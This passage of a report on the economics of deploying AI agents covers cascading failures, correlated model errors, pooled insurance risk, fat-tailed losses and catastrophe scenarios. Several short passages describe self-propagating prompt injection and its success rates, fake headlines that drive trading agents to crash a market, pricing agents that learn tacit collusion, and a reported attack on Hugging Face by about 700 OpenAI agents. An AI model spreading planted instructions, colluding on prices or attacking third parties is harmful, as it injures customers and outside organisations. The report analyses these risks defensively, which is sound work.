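A seller who misleads an agent may earn only the profit on one sale, but the risk is also lower than for stealing money, and much misleading content is just aggressive advertising. More people are therefore likely to try it. A deployer can estimate the loss by giving the agent the same 200 buying decisions twice, the second time with false reviews added to the pages. If 30 decisions get worse, at an average cost of $15, the loss is $2.25 per decision wherever sellers plant such reviews. Having employees make the same decisions from the same pages provides a baseline, because fake reviews fool people too.

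## Failures that spread, shared failures and harm to third parties

An agent that trusts fake reviews and buys a bad laptop costs its user a few hundred dollars. The loss can be far larger if other agents act on its conclusion, if thousands of agents read the same reviews, or if the harm falls on people who never chose to use an agent. Multiplying the average loss per task by the number of tasks misses these effects because it treats each task as separate and usually includes only the deployer's own losses.

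### How one failure causes others

A cascade is a failure that triggers further failures in connected agents or systems. For example, a research agent may get a supplier's price wrong, a planning agent may build a budget on that price, and a purchasing agent may place orders to fit the budget. The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which each failure causes R others on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. The expected total from one original failure is

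1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Near 1, small errors in R matter a great deal. An analyst who knows only that R lies between 0.85 and 0.95 can't tell whether to expect seven failures or 20.

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of agents to reach or someone stops it. It can also die out by luck, for example if the original failure causes no others. If the number of new failures caused by each failure follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, about 42% of cascades die out on their own at R = 1.5. A firm could therefore see a few small incidents and wrongly conclude that errors don't spread in its system.

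In the worked example, the agent's mistakes cost the firm $200,000 a year. If each harmful mistake led to an average of 0.5 others of the same size (R = 0.5), the cost would double and the net benefit would fall from $310,000 to $110,000. At an R of about 0.61, the net benefit would be zero. Tests of a single agent can't detect mistakes spreading between agents, since they contain no other agents. But if the firm took its average harm of $1,000 from the full cost of past incidents, that figure already includes the follow-on damage, and multiplying by 1/(1 − R) would count it twice.

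Planted text can also spread if it instructs each hijacked agent to pass it on. R is then the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the attack success rate. At the 3.1% measured for a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, R reaches 1 when about 32 agents read each message, and at Opus 5's 0.2%, when 500 do. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses success rates from a different test and concludes that ten readers are enough, even with the most resistant leading model in that test. People have already tried such attacks on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where an assessment cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours.

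### Experiments with connected agents

For ordinary errors, R is roughly the number of agents that receive an error multiplied by the chance that each adopts it. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested this with six copies of the model Grok 4.3. A planted error gained an average of 0.67 new adopters when each agent had links to two others, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. With each number of links, about a third of the agents that received the error adopted it, so the increase came from the extra links.

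Niu and colleagues followed 12 of their 36 tasks to the end, and the simple formula did not match how far the error spread. When each agent had two links, so that the agents formed a ring, the error reached an average of one other agent, while the formula predicts two. An agent in a ring that receives an error from one neighbour has only one other neighbour to pass it to, so R falls after the first step. In both denser networks, the error reached a third of the other agents and then stopped, although R started above 1. With only six agents, the error had little room to spread, and agents that had rejected it probably kept rejecting it. R at the start of a cascade is therefore useful as a warning, but it predicts the final damage poorly.

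In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much more complete spread. In each of six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents, they gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including agents whose job was to review the others' work. In the sixth, LangChain, the notice reached an average of 89.2% of agents.

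The experiment's design made the error likely to spread. Each team had only three or four agents, and Xie and colleagues placed the error in the first agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow. The experiment therefore measures how far an error spreads once an agent has accepted it, but not how often agents accept one.

In a second test in the same paper, closer to ordinary work, Xie and colleagues put false claims into the messages that agents read. Plainly stated claims rarely affected the final result. The main exception was one framework working on maths problems, where such claims corrupted 46.7% of results. Claims presented as company policy or as approved by an administrator corrupted at least 85% of results in five frameworks and between 32% and 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. An honest mistake may therefore spread mainly when it looks official, like a wrong figure in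 a finished report from the finance department.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two of the frameworks, a coordinator exchanges messages with several workers. An error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A deployer who can't check every agent should probably check the coordinator first.

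Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found a similar pattern among 10,000 simulated agents. Pairs of agents each chose one of two words and tried to match. Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always used the other and measured how many it took to make the whole population switch. In the most uneven network, the median needed was 3% of the population when the added agents were in the best-connected positions, 16% when they were in random positions and 35% when they were in poorly connected ones.

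These percentages should not be applied directly to a company's agents. The simulation copied the behaviour of four older models, including GPT-4o, and its agents chose between two words, neither of which was correct. An agent that can look up the right price has a reason to resist its neighbours, which the simulated agents lacked. The ranking of positions is more reliable because it held in every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested.

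### What keeps errors from spreading

Few organisations have built the kind of network used in these experiments. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms rarely connected agents on purpose. Customer-facing systems often ran only one agent at a time and gave each new agent the full original request, which left little room for misunderstanding. R is probably low in such systems. Agents working for different employees can still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code.

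Checks between agents can also limit the spread of errors. Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with facts it has already confirmed, and returns any contradictions to the sender. In tests with a planted error, the final result was free of that error in 32% of runs when agents only reviewed their own messages, 89% with the layer at its fastest setting, and 94% at its strictest. For each usable result, the models processed about two-thirds more text at the fastest setting and 4.5 times as much at the strictest.

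The layer had to block errors as well as find them. When the researchers removed the blocking step, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, barely better than with no protection. Two rival methods kept the error out of more than three-quarters of results but produced a usable, error-free result in only 11% and 16% of runs. A deployer that counts only the errors a safeguard stops could choose one that also prevents most of the work from getting done.

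Fewer connections can help, although the evidence is mixed. Niu and colleagues cite an experiment in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. Their own analysis adds that if each agent can send only a fixed amount of communication, extra recipients weaken each link and R stays the same. In Passaro and colleagues' simulation, sparse networks were often easier to tip than a fully connected population. For the model Phi-4, randomly placed stubborn agents had to make up 29% of a fully connected population to overturn its preferred word, but only 13% of the sparsest network. When an agent has few neighbours, a single stubborn one accounts for a large share of what it hears.

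Sparse networks also give agents fewer chances to correct each other. Suppose each agent in a group of 32 is right 65% of the time and adopts the majority view among itself and its neighbours. Niu and colleagues calculate that each agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With the link strength they chose for illustration, R would be 0.64 at 16 links if agents adopted a third of the errors they received, so a network could be both safe and accurate. If agents adopted two-thirds of the errors, R would be 1.28, and no network could be both.

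### Agents that fail together

A majority vote works this well only if the agents make independent errors. Agents that share a model, tool or data source can have a common-mode failure, in which many go wrong together even if they never communicate. Even different models make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the figures were 42% and 13%. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different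 companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm using one to check the other would have caught almost none of those errors.

Models can share more wrong answers than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are tempting, including to people. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. To measure how different two models were, they compressed the models' writing together, since texts with shared patterns compress into a smaller file. The overlap in errors stayed above chance even for the most different pairs, but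 it was about half as large as for the most similar ones. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, though the relationship was fairly weak.

Shared errors weaken any safeguard in which one model checks another. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each get 10% of questions wrong, and the reviewer misses an error only when it makes the same one. If their errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would agree on a third of those, so an error would get through on one question in 300. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If both were wrong on 5% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, errors would get through on three questions in 100, nine times as many.

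Adding more models helps only a little, for the same reason. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.68 between forecasters' errors, if every pair is equally correlated. Averaging ten such forecasts removes little of the error, although they may look like a broad range of opinion.

### Why pooling does not remove shared risk

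Large firms and insurers usually deal with uncertain losses by pooling many of them, so that high and low losses offset each other. If each agent's yearly loss has a standard deviation of $5,000 and the losses are independent, the average loss among N agents has a standard deviation of $5,000/√N, which is $50 for 10,000 agents.

Now suppose there is also a chance q each year of a shared shock, such as a faulty model update. The mean loss per agent is μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a year with a shock. In a very large pool, individual luck cancels out, but the average loss still jumps between μ₀ and μ₁. Write D for the difference, μ₁ − μ₀. The long-run mean is μ₀ + qD, so the average loss is qD below the mean in ordinary years and (1 − q)D above it in shock years. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

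(1 − q) × (qD)² + q × ((1 − q)D)² = q(1 − q)D²

The result does not depend on the number of agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* to argue that insurers can't rely on pooling alone to cover failures such as bad model updates.

With q = 1% and a difference of $10,000, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × $10,000², so the standard deviation is about $995 per agent. The table shows that a larger pool helps little once individual luck has mostly averaged out.

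| Agents in the pool | Standard deviation of average loss, independent losses only | With the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,098 |
| 100 | $500 | $1,114 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $996 |
| 1,000,000 | $5 | $995 |

The shock hardly changes the standard deviation for a single agent, so a deployer with one agent could reasonably ignore it, but it is nearly all of the risk for an insurer with 10,000 agents. It adds an average of $100 per agent to the yearly loss, or $1 million across the pool. In a typical century, though, the insurer would pay an extra $100 million in one year and nothing extra in the other 99.

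Using different models reduces this risk if the models fail independently. Suppose the pool is split equally among three models, each with an independent 1% annual chance of a shock. The expected loss stays the same, but its standard deviation falls from $995 to about $574. Some shock now occurs in almost 3% of years, but it usually affects only a third of the agents, and all three models fail together in one year in a million. If the three models depend on the same cloud provider or read the same false news story, much of the protection disappears.

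### Market crashes and the CrowdStrike outage

Automated trading is a precedent for both cascades and shared reactions. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion. Reid and colleagues note that trading algorithms contributed, though none used an LLM. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. AI agents in 2026 could react to such a hoax in the same way.

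Wang and Saxena gave three recent models a fake headline about a stock, and all three sold their whole position. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits that operated outside the models prevented both effects.

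The comparison with market crashes works best for agents that respond to a shared signal and change it by responding. A trading agent that sells lowers the price that every other trading agent sees. Shopping agents could affect prices in a similar way, but more slowly. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical insurance market in which one company cuts its price, a crowd of agents switches to it, the company raises its price again, and the crowd moves on. An agent that writes internal reports doesn't change a shared signal in this way, so a market crash is a poor guide to its risks.

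Most of the $1 trillion lost in the market crash returned when prices recovered, and anyone who sold at the bottom lost roughly what the buyer gained. Much of the damage was therefore a transfer from sellers to buyers, whereas a deleted database or a missed hospital appointment is a loss to society as a whole. The size of a future crash would depend partly on how much money agents control. Wang and Saxena report that the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, but that figure does not show how much money the accounts hold or how similarly they trade.

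The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a closer precedent for a faulty model update. The security company sent its customers a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a company that models technology outages for insurers, put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Unlike Knight Capital, which lost money through its own mistake, the thousands of organisations hit by this failure had made no mistake that day, and their own records would have given them little warning.

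An AI developer could send a faulty update to thousands of firms as quickly as CrowdStrike did, but repair might be easier. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to fix many of the crashed machines one by one. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can restore the previous version for everyone at once.

A faulty model might be harder to notice, however, than a computer that won't start. A model that has become slightly worse at reading invoices may approve wrong payments for weeks, and restoring the old version would not recover that money. The CrowdStrike losses are reasonable evidence of what a sudden, obvious failure of a widely used supplier can cost, but they could be too high or too low for a faulty model. The cost for each firm would depend on whether it still had people who could do the agent's work.

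### Harm to people outside the deployment

The CrowdStrike outage harmed airline passengers, who had not bought the software. A deployer has little reason to include such harm in its own evaluation, and a cascade can make the omission very large. Suppose each failure inside a firm causes an average of 0.5 more inside the firm and 0.4 elsewhere, while each outside failure causes an average of 0.9 more, all outside. One original failure inside the firm then leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, failures including itself, but only 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, are inside the firm. If each failure costs $1,000, the firm counts $2,000 of a $10,000 loss.

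Even a firm that wanted to count the other $8,000 might not be able to. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a failure from one company to the next unless the companies have agreed on how to join their records. In their example, the buyer's agent uses a data field labelled "deadline" to mean the day the goods must arrive, while the supplier's agent uses it to mean the day they must leave the warehouse, and both firms' logs show a successful order. The firm that made the first mistake also can't reverse its effects alone once the other has shipped the goods.

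Agents can also harm outsiders who do no business with the deployer. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Sometimes a deployer counts harm to others as a benefit. Reid and colleagues describe pricing agents that learn on their own that price cuts start price wars and that rivals often follow price rises. Prices then settle above the competitive level. Evidence of this comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors. If a seller's agent raises the price of 100,000 items by $2 and sales hold up, the seller's evaluation shows a gain of $200,000. Customers have lost the same amount, so society gains nothing, and it is worse off if some customers stop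 buying.

Shared errors can likewise harm people who have no contract with any of the deployers. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used AI models to rank the same job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. No single firm would notice, since each would still interview a quarter of the applicants.

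Not all of that 20% is harm, because weak applicants should do badly with most employers. The people harmed are suitable applicants whom the models reject for the same mistaken reason. Human recruiters also share prejudices, but the simulation doesn't compare them with the models. To estimate how much harm the agents add, an analyst would need both people and models to rank the same applicants, then count the suitable ones whom every firm rejects under the human rankings and under the models' rankings.

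## Rare extreme losses and why averages leave them out

The firm in the worked example put the average harm from a mistake at $1,000. It could get such a figure by dividing its total past losses by the number of incidents. That works well when most losses are similar in size. If a few incidents cost thousands of times more than the rest, most firms' records will contain none of them, and their averages will be far too low.

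### When a few losses make up most of the total

Such losses have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate averages. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a fatter tail. If the minimum loss m is $1,000 and α is 1.1, half of all losses are below about $1,900, but the mean is mα/(α − 1), or $11,000.

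Losses above x account for a share (m/x)^(α − 1) of the expected loss, which equals one half when x is 1,024 times the minimum loss m. Half of the expected loss therefore comes from incidents that cost more than $1,024,000, and only one incident in 2,048 is that large. A firm with 200 incidents on record has a 91% chance of having seen no incidents that large. In that case, its average loss will be around $5,500, half the true expected loss.

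Thin-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls at least exponentially as the loss grows, don't cause this problem. Losses over $110,000 account for 62% of the expected loss in the Pareto example, but only 0.05% in an exponential distribution with the same $11,000 mean.

The result depends heavily on the tail index, as the table shows for a minimum loss of $1,000.

| Tail index | Mean loss | Half the expected loss comes from losses above | How common such losses are | Chance that 200 incidents include none |
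|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1 in 4 | almost 0% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | $4,000 | 1 in 8 | almost 0% |
| 1.2 | $6,000 | $32,000 | 1 in 64 | 4% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $1,024,000 | 1 in 2,048 | 91% |
| 1.05 | $21,000 | $1.05 billion | 1 in 2.1 million | 99.99% |

An analyst who suspects a Pareto distribution can estimate the tail index from the 200 losses instead of averaging them. But the standard error would be about 0.08, so the plausible range would run from roughly 0.95 to 1.25. The mean loss is $5,000 if the index is 1.25 and infinite if it is 1 or below. The estimate also assumes that losses larger than any on record follow the same pattern as the smaller ones.

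Real losses have a limit, but it may be too high to help much. If no loss could exceed $1 billion, the mean in the example would still be about $8,500.

It is uncertain whether agents' losses are this fat-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, warns that they could become heavy-tailed if developers and deployers make little effort to control extreme risks. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but cascades are one reason to take it seriously. When each failure causes almost one more on average, most cascades stay small and a few become enormous.

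If the forecast is right, insurers will struggle to pool the risk even without a shared failure. When losses have thin tails, an insurer can halve the typical error in its average loss by selling four times as many policies, but at a tail index of 1.1 it would need to sell about 2,000 times as many.

### What CVaR adds

A manager concerned about bad outcomes can use value at risk (VaR), the loss that outcomes exceed only a given percentage of the time. In the Pareto example, 5% of losses exceed $15,200, so VaR95 is $15,200. That figure would be the same if the worst losses were ten times larger. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a much more informative measure of the danger because it averages all the losses beyond that point. In this example, CVaR95 is about $168,000.

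Estimating CVaR still requires data or assumptions. With 200 incidents, the CVaR95 estimate is the average of the ten largest losses. If none of them exceeded $1,024,000, the estimate would typically be around $58,000, about a third of the true value.

*READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, warns that tail estimates are weak when a test contains few extreme losses. It requires the deployer to choose the tail level and the acceptable risk before seeing the results, so the deployer can't pick whichever level makes its agent look safe. The deployer must also allow for statistical error instead of relying on a single estimate. These rules are sensible, but they can't provide data on disasters that never occurred in testing.

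CVaR can also be the same for very different dangers. A one-in-200 chance of losing $100 million in a year adds $10 million to CVaR95, because years with that loss make up a tenth of the worst 5%. A one-in-2,000 chance of losing $1 billion adds the same amount, although a large company might survive the first loss but not the second.

### A disaster in the worked example

The firm in the worked example expects a net benefit of $310,000 a year. Suppose its agent also has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing a $100 million disaster, perhaps by leaking or destroying the records of every customer. Both numbers are invented. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, so the net benefit becomes

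$310,000 − 0.005 × $100,000,000 = −$190,000

The firm should not deploy the agent on these terms, although the problem would not appear in its accounts in 199 years out of 200. The disaster costs an average of $5 per task when spread over 100,000 tasks, almost as much as the $6 each task is worth.

Nobody is likely to know that the probability is exactly one in 200. The firm can instead calculate the break-even probability, at which the net benefit falls to zero:

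Break-even probability = net benefit without the disaster / loss from the disaster

Here the break-even probability is $310,000 / $100,000,000, or 0.31% a year, which is about once in 320 years. The firm then only has to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower. Reducing the possible loss makes that judgement easier. If the firm split its records between two systems so that the agent could reach only half of them, and the loss fell to $50 million, the break-even probability would double to 0.62%. If the true probability were one in 200 a year, the agent would then be worth $60,000 a year.

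### How much a clean record shows

Statisticians' rule of three, a rule of thumb for tests without failures, also applies when a firm argues that its agent has run for years without a disaster. If the years are independent, the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability of disaster, p, is about 3/n after n such years, because at that value the chance of no disaster, (1 − p)^n, is only about 5%.

The firm would need 3/0.0031, or about 970, independent years without a disaster to show that the probability is below 0.31%. Ten such years provide almost no evidence, because an agent with a one-in-200 yearly risk would get through them 95% of the time. It would get through a hundred years 61% of the time.

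| Loss from the disaster | Break-even probability per year | Clean independent years needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 31% | 10 |
| $10 million | 3.1% | 97 |
| $100 million | 0.31% | 970 |
| $1 billion | 0.031% | 9,700 |

A thousand firms could collect a thousand deployment-years in one year, but those years are not independent if all the firms use the same model. A year without a disaster would still be good evidence about failures that depend on each firm's own permissions and backups, but for a faulty update that reaches every firm at once, it would be closer to one year of evidence than to a thousand.

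Old evidence also loses value when developers replace a model. Xu and colleagues recommend that insurance contracts specify whether they cover losses under a new model version. A firm should likewise consider whether its clean record still applies, since years without trouble under the old model may be weak evidence about the new one.

The firm can also estimate the probability of a disaster from how often its safeguards fail. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails in 5% of years. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of years, which is below the break-even probability. But if one failure raises the chance of the other from 5% to 10%, perhaps because both safeguards run on the same server, both fail in 0.5% of years, and the agent is no longer worth deploying. The firm can learn how often each safeguard fails much sooner from tests than from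 a record of disasters, but it also needs to test how often the two fail together.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no reliable value. His argument is about society's total consumption rather than one firm's losses. It starts from a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. If consumption is C, the value of a little more, called marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people after they lose 90% of their consumption.

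Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and writes the logarithm of future consumption as

ln C = μ + sZ

where μ is the known average, Z is a random shock and s is the scale of the shocks. Z can have thin tails. But nobody knows s, so analysts must estimate it from a limited number of observations, and nothing they know beforehand puts a firm upper limit on it. When Z follows the normal distribution, this uncertainty turns the forecast into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them thin.

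Expected marginal utility is then infinite. As the disaster gets larger, its probability falls according to a power law while marginal utility rises exponentially, so marginal utility eventually rises faster than the probability falls. Society should apparently give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman removes the infinity, which he does not take literally, by assuming a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. With η = 2, it is about 1% of today's consumption if that amount is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 0.1% if the amount is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as this amount does, however much data analysts have. Any cutoff gives a finite answer, but the answer depends on where analysts put the cutoff,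 and they have little evidence to guide them.

Weitzman acknowledges that his theorem does not apply to losses that can affect only a small part of someone's wealth. It therefore does not apply to an agent that buys office supplies with a $200 limit. It could matter for a government considering catastrophes that would affect the whole economy, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

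Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, finds those assumptions too strong. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000, and no society behaves like that. Fat tails lead to an infinite result only if they are very fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

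Nordhaus tested this on changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of at least 15% over ten-year periods were surprisingly common, at 11% of cases. The tail index was 4.22 for these declines and 2.36 for those over 70%. Nordhaus calculated that even an index of 3 would give an infinite result only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

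The margin is smaller than that because the measured index describes the chance that consumption falls below a given level, whereas Nordhaus's condition uses the probability density, whose exponent is one lower. With an index of 3, the result is already infinite at η = 3, and with an index of 2.36, at η = 2.36. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range for η. The data therefore don't rule out Weitzman's result, but they don't establish it either, since the most extreme observations all come from Liberia's economic collapse.

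Pindyck objects that marginal utility can't be infinite. It may become very large as people approach starvation, but it must have a limit, and any limit makes the expected value finite even if the tail is fat. Pindyck compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed forecast of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. If marginal utility stops rising before warming reaches nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one.

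Limiting marginal utility removes the infinity but not Weitzman's practical problem. In Pindyck's model with η = 2, the thin-tailed forecast gives an expected marginal utility of about 13 once the limit is high. The fat-tailed forecast gives 63 if marginal utility stops rising after people have lost 99% of their consumption, and 298 if it stops at 99.9%. An analyst would have to choose between those limits with almost no evidence. Weitzman had anticipated the proposal to set a limit, and in Weitzman (2011) he said he was more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technical details.

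Nordhaus suggests testing less dramatic cases by including rarer and rarer events and checking whether the decision keeps changing. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.1, the expected loss is about $3,800 if the analyst ignores the largest 1% of losses. It rises to $5,100 if the analyst ignores only the largest one in 1,000, $6,200 for one in 10,000 and $7,900 for one in a million. The figures approach a finite expected loss of $11,000, but an analyst who stopped at one in 1,000 would miss more than half of it.

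Nordhaus also points out that a catastrophe matters to a decision only if the decision can affect it. If a faulty model would shut down the banks whether or not one more firm used it, that firm should count only the extra harm its own agent adds.

### How the tail drops out of an evaluation

A firm can unintentionally leave rare disasters out of its evaluation. The table applies six common omissions to the worked example, where the full expected cost of the disaster is $500,000 a year and the true net benefit is −$190,000. The figures are again invented.

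| Omission | What the firm counts | Expected cost of the disaster | Apparent net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record | No disaster in ten years, so a probability of zero | $0 | $310,000 |
| Capped severity | Only the $5 million it could lose before going bankrupt | $25,000 | $285,000 |
| Unlisted scenario | Only the dangers already in its risk register | $0 | $310,000 |
| Excluded third parties | Its own $20 million loss, but not $80 million borne by others | $100,000 | $210,000 |
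| Assumed independence | Two safeguards that never fail for the same reason | $250,000 | $60,000 |
| Rounding to zero | One disaster in 20 million tasks, entered as 0.00% | $0 | $310,000 |

Any one of these is enough to make a harmful deployment look profitable. But not all of them are mistakes from the firm's point of view. A firm worth $5 million can't lose more than that, so better statistics would not change its decision. Kolt makes a similar point in a law review article on unexpected disasters caused by AI, arguing that developers bear little of the cost when harm is spread across society.

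Treating an improbable or unquantified danger as zero can look like good practice. According to Kolt, conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that a desire for rigour can lead analysts to treat catastrophes as a side issue. The 2003 US guidance that Farber reviewed directed agencies to present several scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but did not explain how to develop the scenarios or use the results. Analysts may then count a danger without a probability as zero, as they may an effect without a price.

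Published methods for evaluating agents avoid only some of these omissions. Srivastava and Sah's expected-loss equation can account for rare disasters, but only if the average severity used in it includes them. Their lender example uses a single figure of $50,000 for every harmful failure. The main test in *READY or Not* counts only whether the agent succeeds or fails, so a $10 failure weighs the same as a $10 million one. CVaR is an optional addition for work where the size of a loss matters, but deployers should always use it when their agent can move money or delete records.

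Insurers have more reason to study rare extreme losses because they pay for them. Xu and colleagues conclude from a simulation that better information about individual risks can't fix a premium formula that leaves out shared shocks and the capital needed for extreme losses. They also want customers to disclose their agents' transaction limits and access to live systems, which would help an insurer estimate the largest possible loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a wider range of dangers, including the loss of control over advanced AI systems, but it draws on public incident databases and lawsuits that cover only a few years of agents' use.

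### Scenarios nobody has listed

Longer records and better statistics don't help with a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. It proposes a regular process for moving events from the third group into the second.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a process in which one team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its yearly probability and the resulting losses. The organisers add the result to their estimate of total risk, publish it and start again with a new story. The idea comes from a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One of its scenarios specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner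 in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in it and the direction of the wind. A story about agents could specify which model received a faulty update, how many hospitals used it and how long the fault went unnoticed.

The paper also calculates what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. If an imagined disaster occurs at a rate λ per year, costs ξ on average, and would come to the analyst's attention anyway with probability π, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by an average of

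(1 − π) × λ × ξ

An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking, unaided, of the disaster in the worked example would on average leave out $400,000 a year in expected losses (0.8 × 0.005 × $100 million).

This formula assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so it isn't evidence that their estimates are accurate. The proofs also use the moment-generating function, which does not exist for a Pareto distribution. The formula for the average still works if the tail index is above 1, but the paper's variance results fail at an index of 2 or below, where the variance is infinite.

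A more serious objection is that imagined disasters can inflate the estimated risk without limit. Suppose someone describes a way for the firm's agent to start a $100 trillion catastrophe, with a probability of one in 10 million a year. The expected cost is $10 million a year, 32 times the agent's net benefit. If the probability is one in 10 billion, the expected cost is $10,000. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so someone could block almost any deployment by imagining a larger disaster.

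Carpenter and colleagues argue that a regulator should not impose the strictest rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world. Their main protection is to separate the storytellers, who imagine disasters, from the underwriters, who estimate how likely those disasters are, so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. In their model, this helps if the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. But the errors seem at least as likely to grow, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

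To avoid inflating the total risk, an analyst should also combine overlapping scenarios before adding up their probabilities, since ten stories about an agent deleting customer records may describe the same danger ten times. The total should also fit what has already happened. If the scenarios imply that each firm has a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million disaster, and 10,000 firms run similar agents, about 100 such disasters should occur each year. If none occurs, the estimate is too high, unless the disasters would come from a shared failure that hits all the firms together.

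Budgets also limit spending on prevention. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of GDP to prevent if it were the only one. Society can't spend 120% of GDP, so it has to pay less for each and compare them. A firm with a long list of imagined disasters faces the same problem and can start with those that are cheap to prevent. Removing an agent's permission to delete backups costs very little, so it may be worth doing even if the probability of the disaster is well below 0.31%.

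## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

A firm may have no basis for judging whether the probability of a disaster that has never happened is above or below the break-even probability, but it still has to decide. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and people who agree on every payoff can reach different decisions by using different rules.

### One choice under several rules

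Suppose a company can give a purchasing agent to all its departments, give it to a few departments with low spending limits, or wait a year. The agent either works as intended or has a flaw that attackers exploit. The table gives invented figures for the company's net benefit in each case.

| Option | Agent is sound | Attackers exploit a flaw | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
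| Deploy widely | $10 million | −$30 million | −$30 million | $30 million |
| Deploy with limits | $6 million | −$4 million | −$4 million | $4 million |
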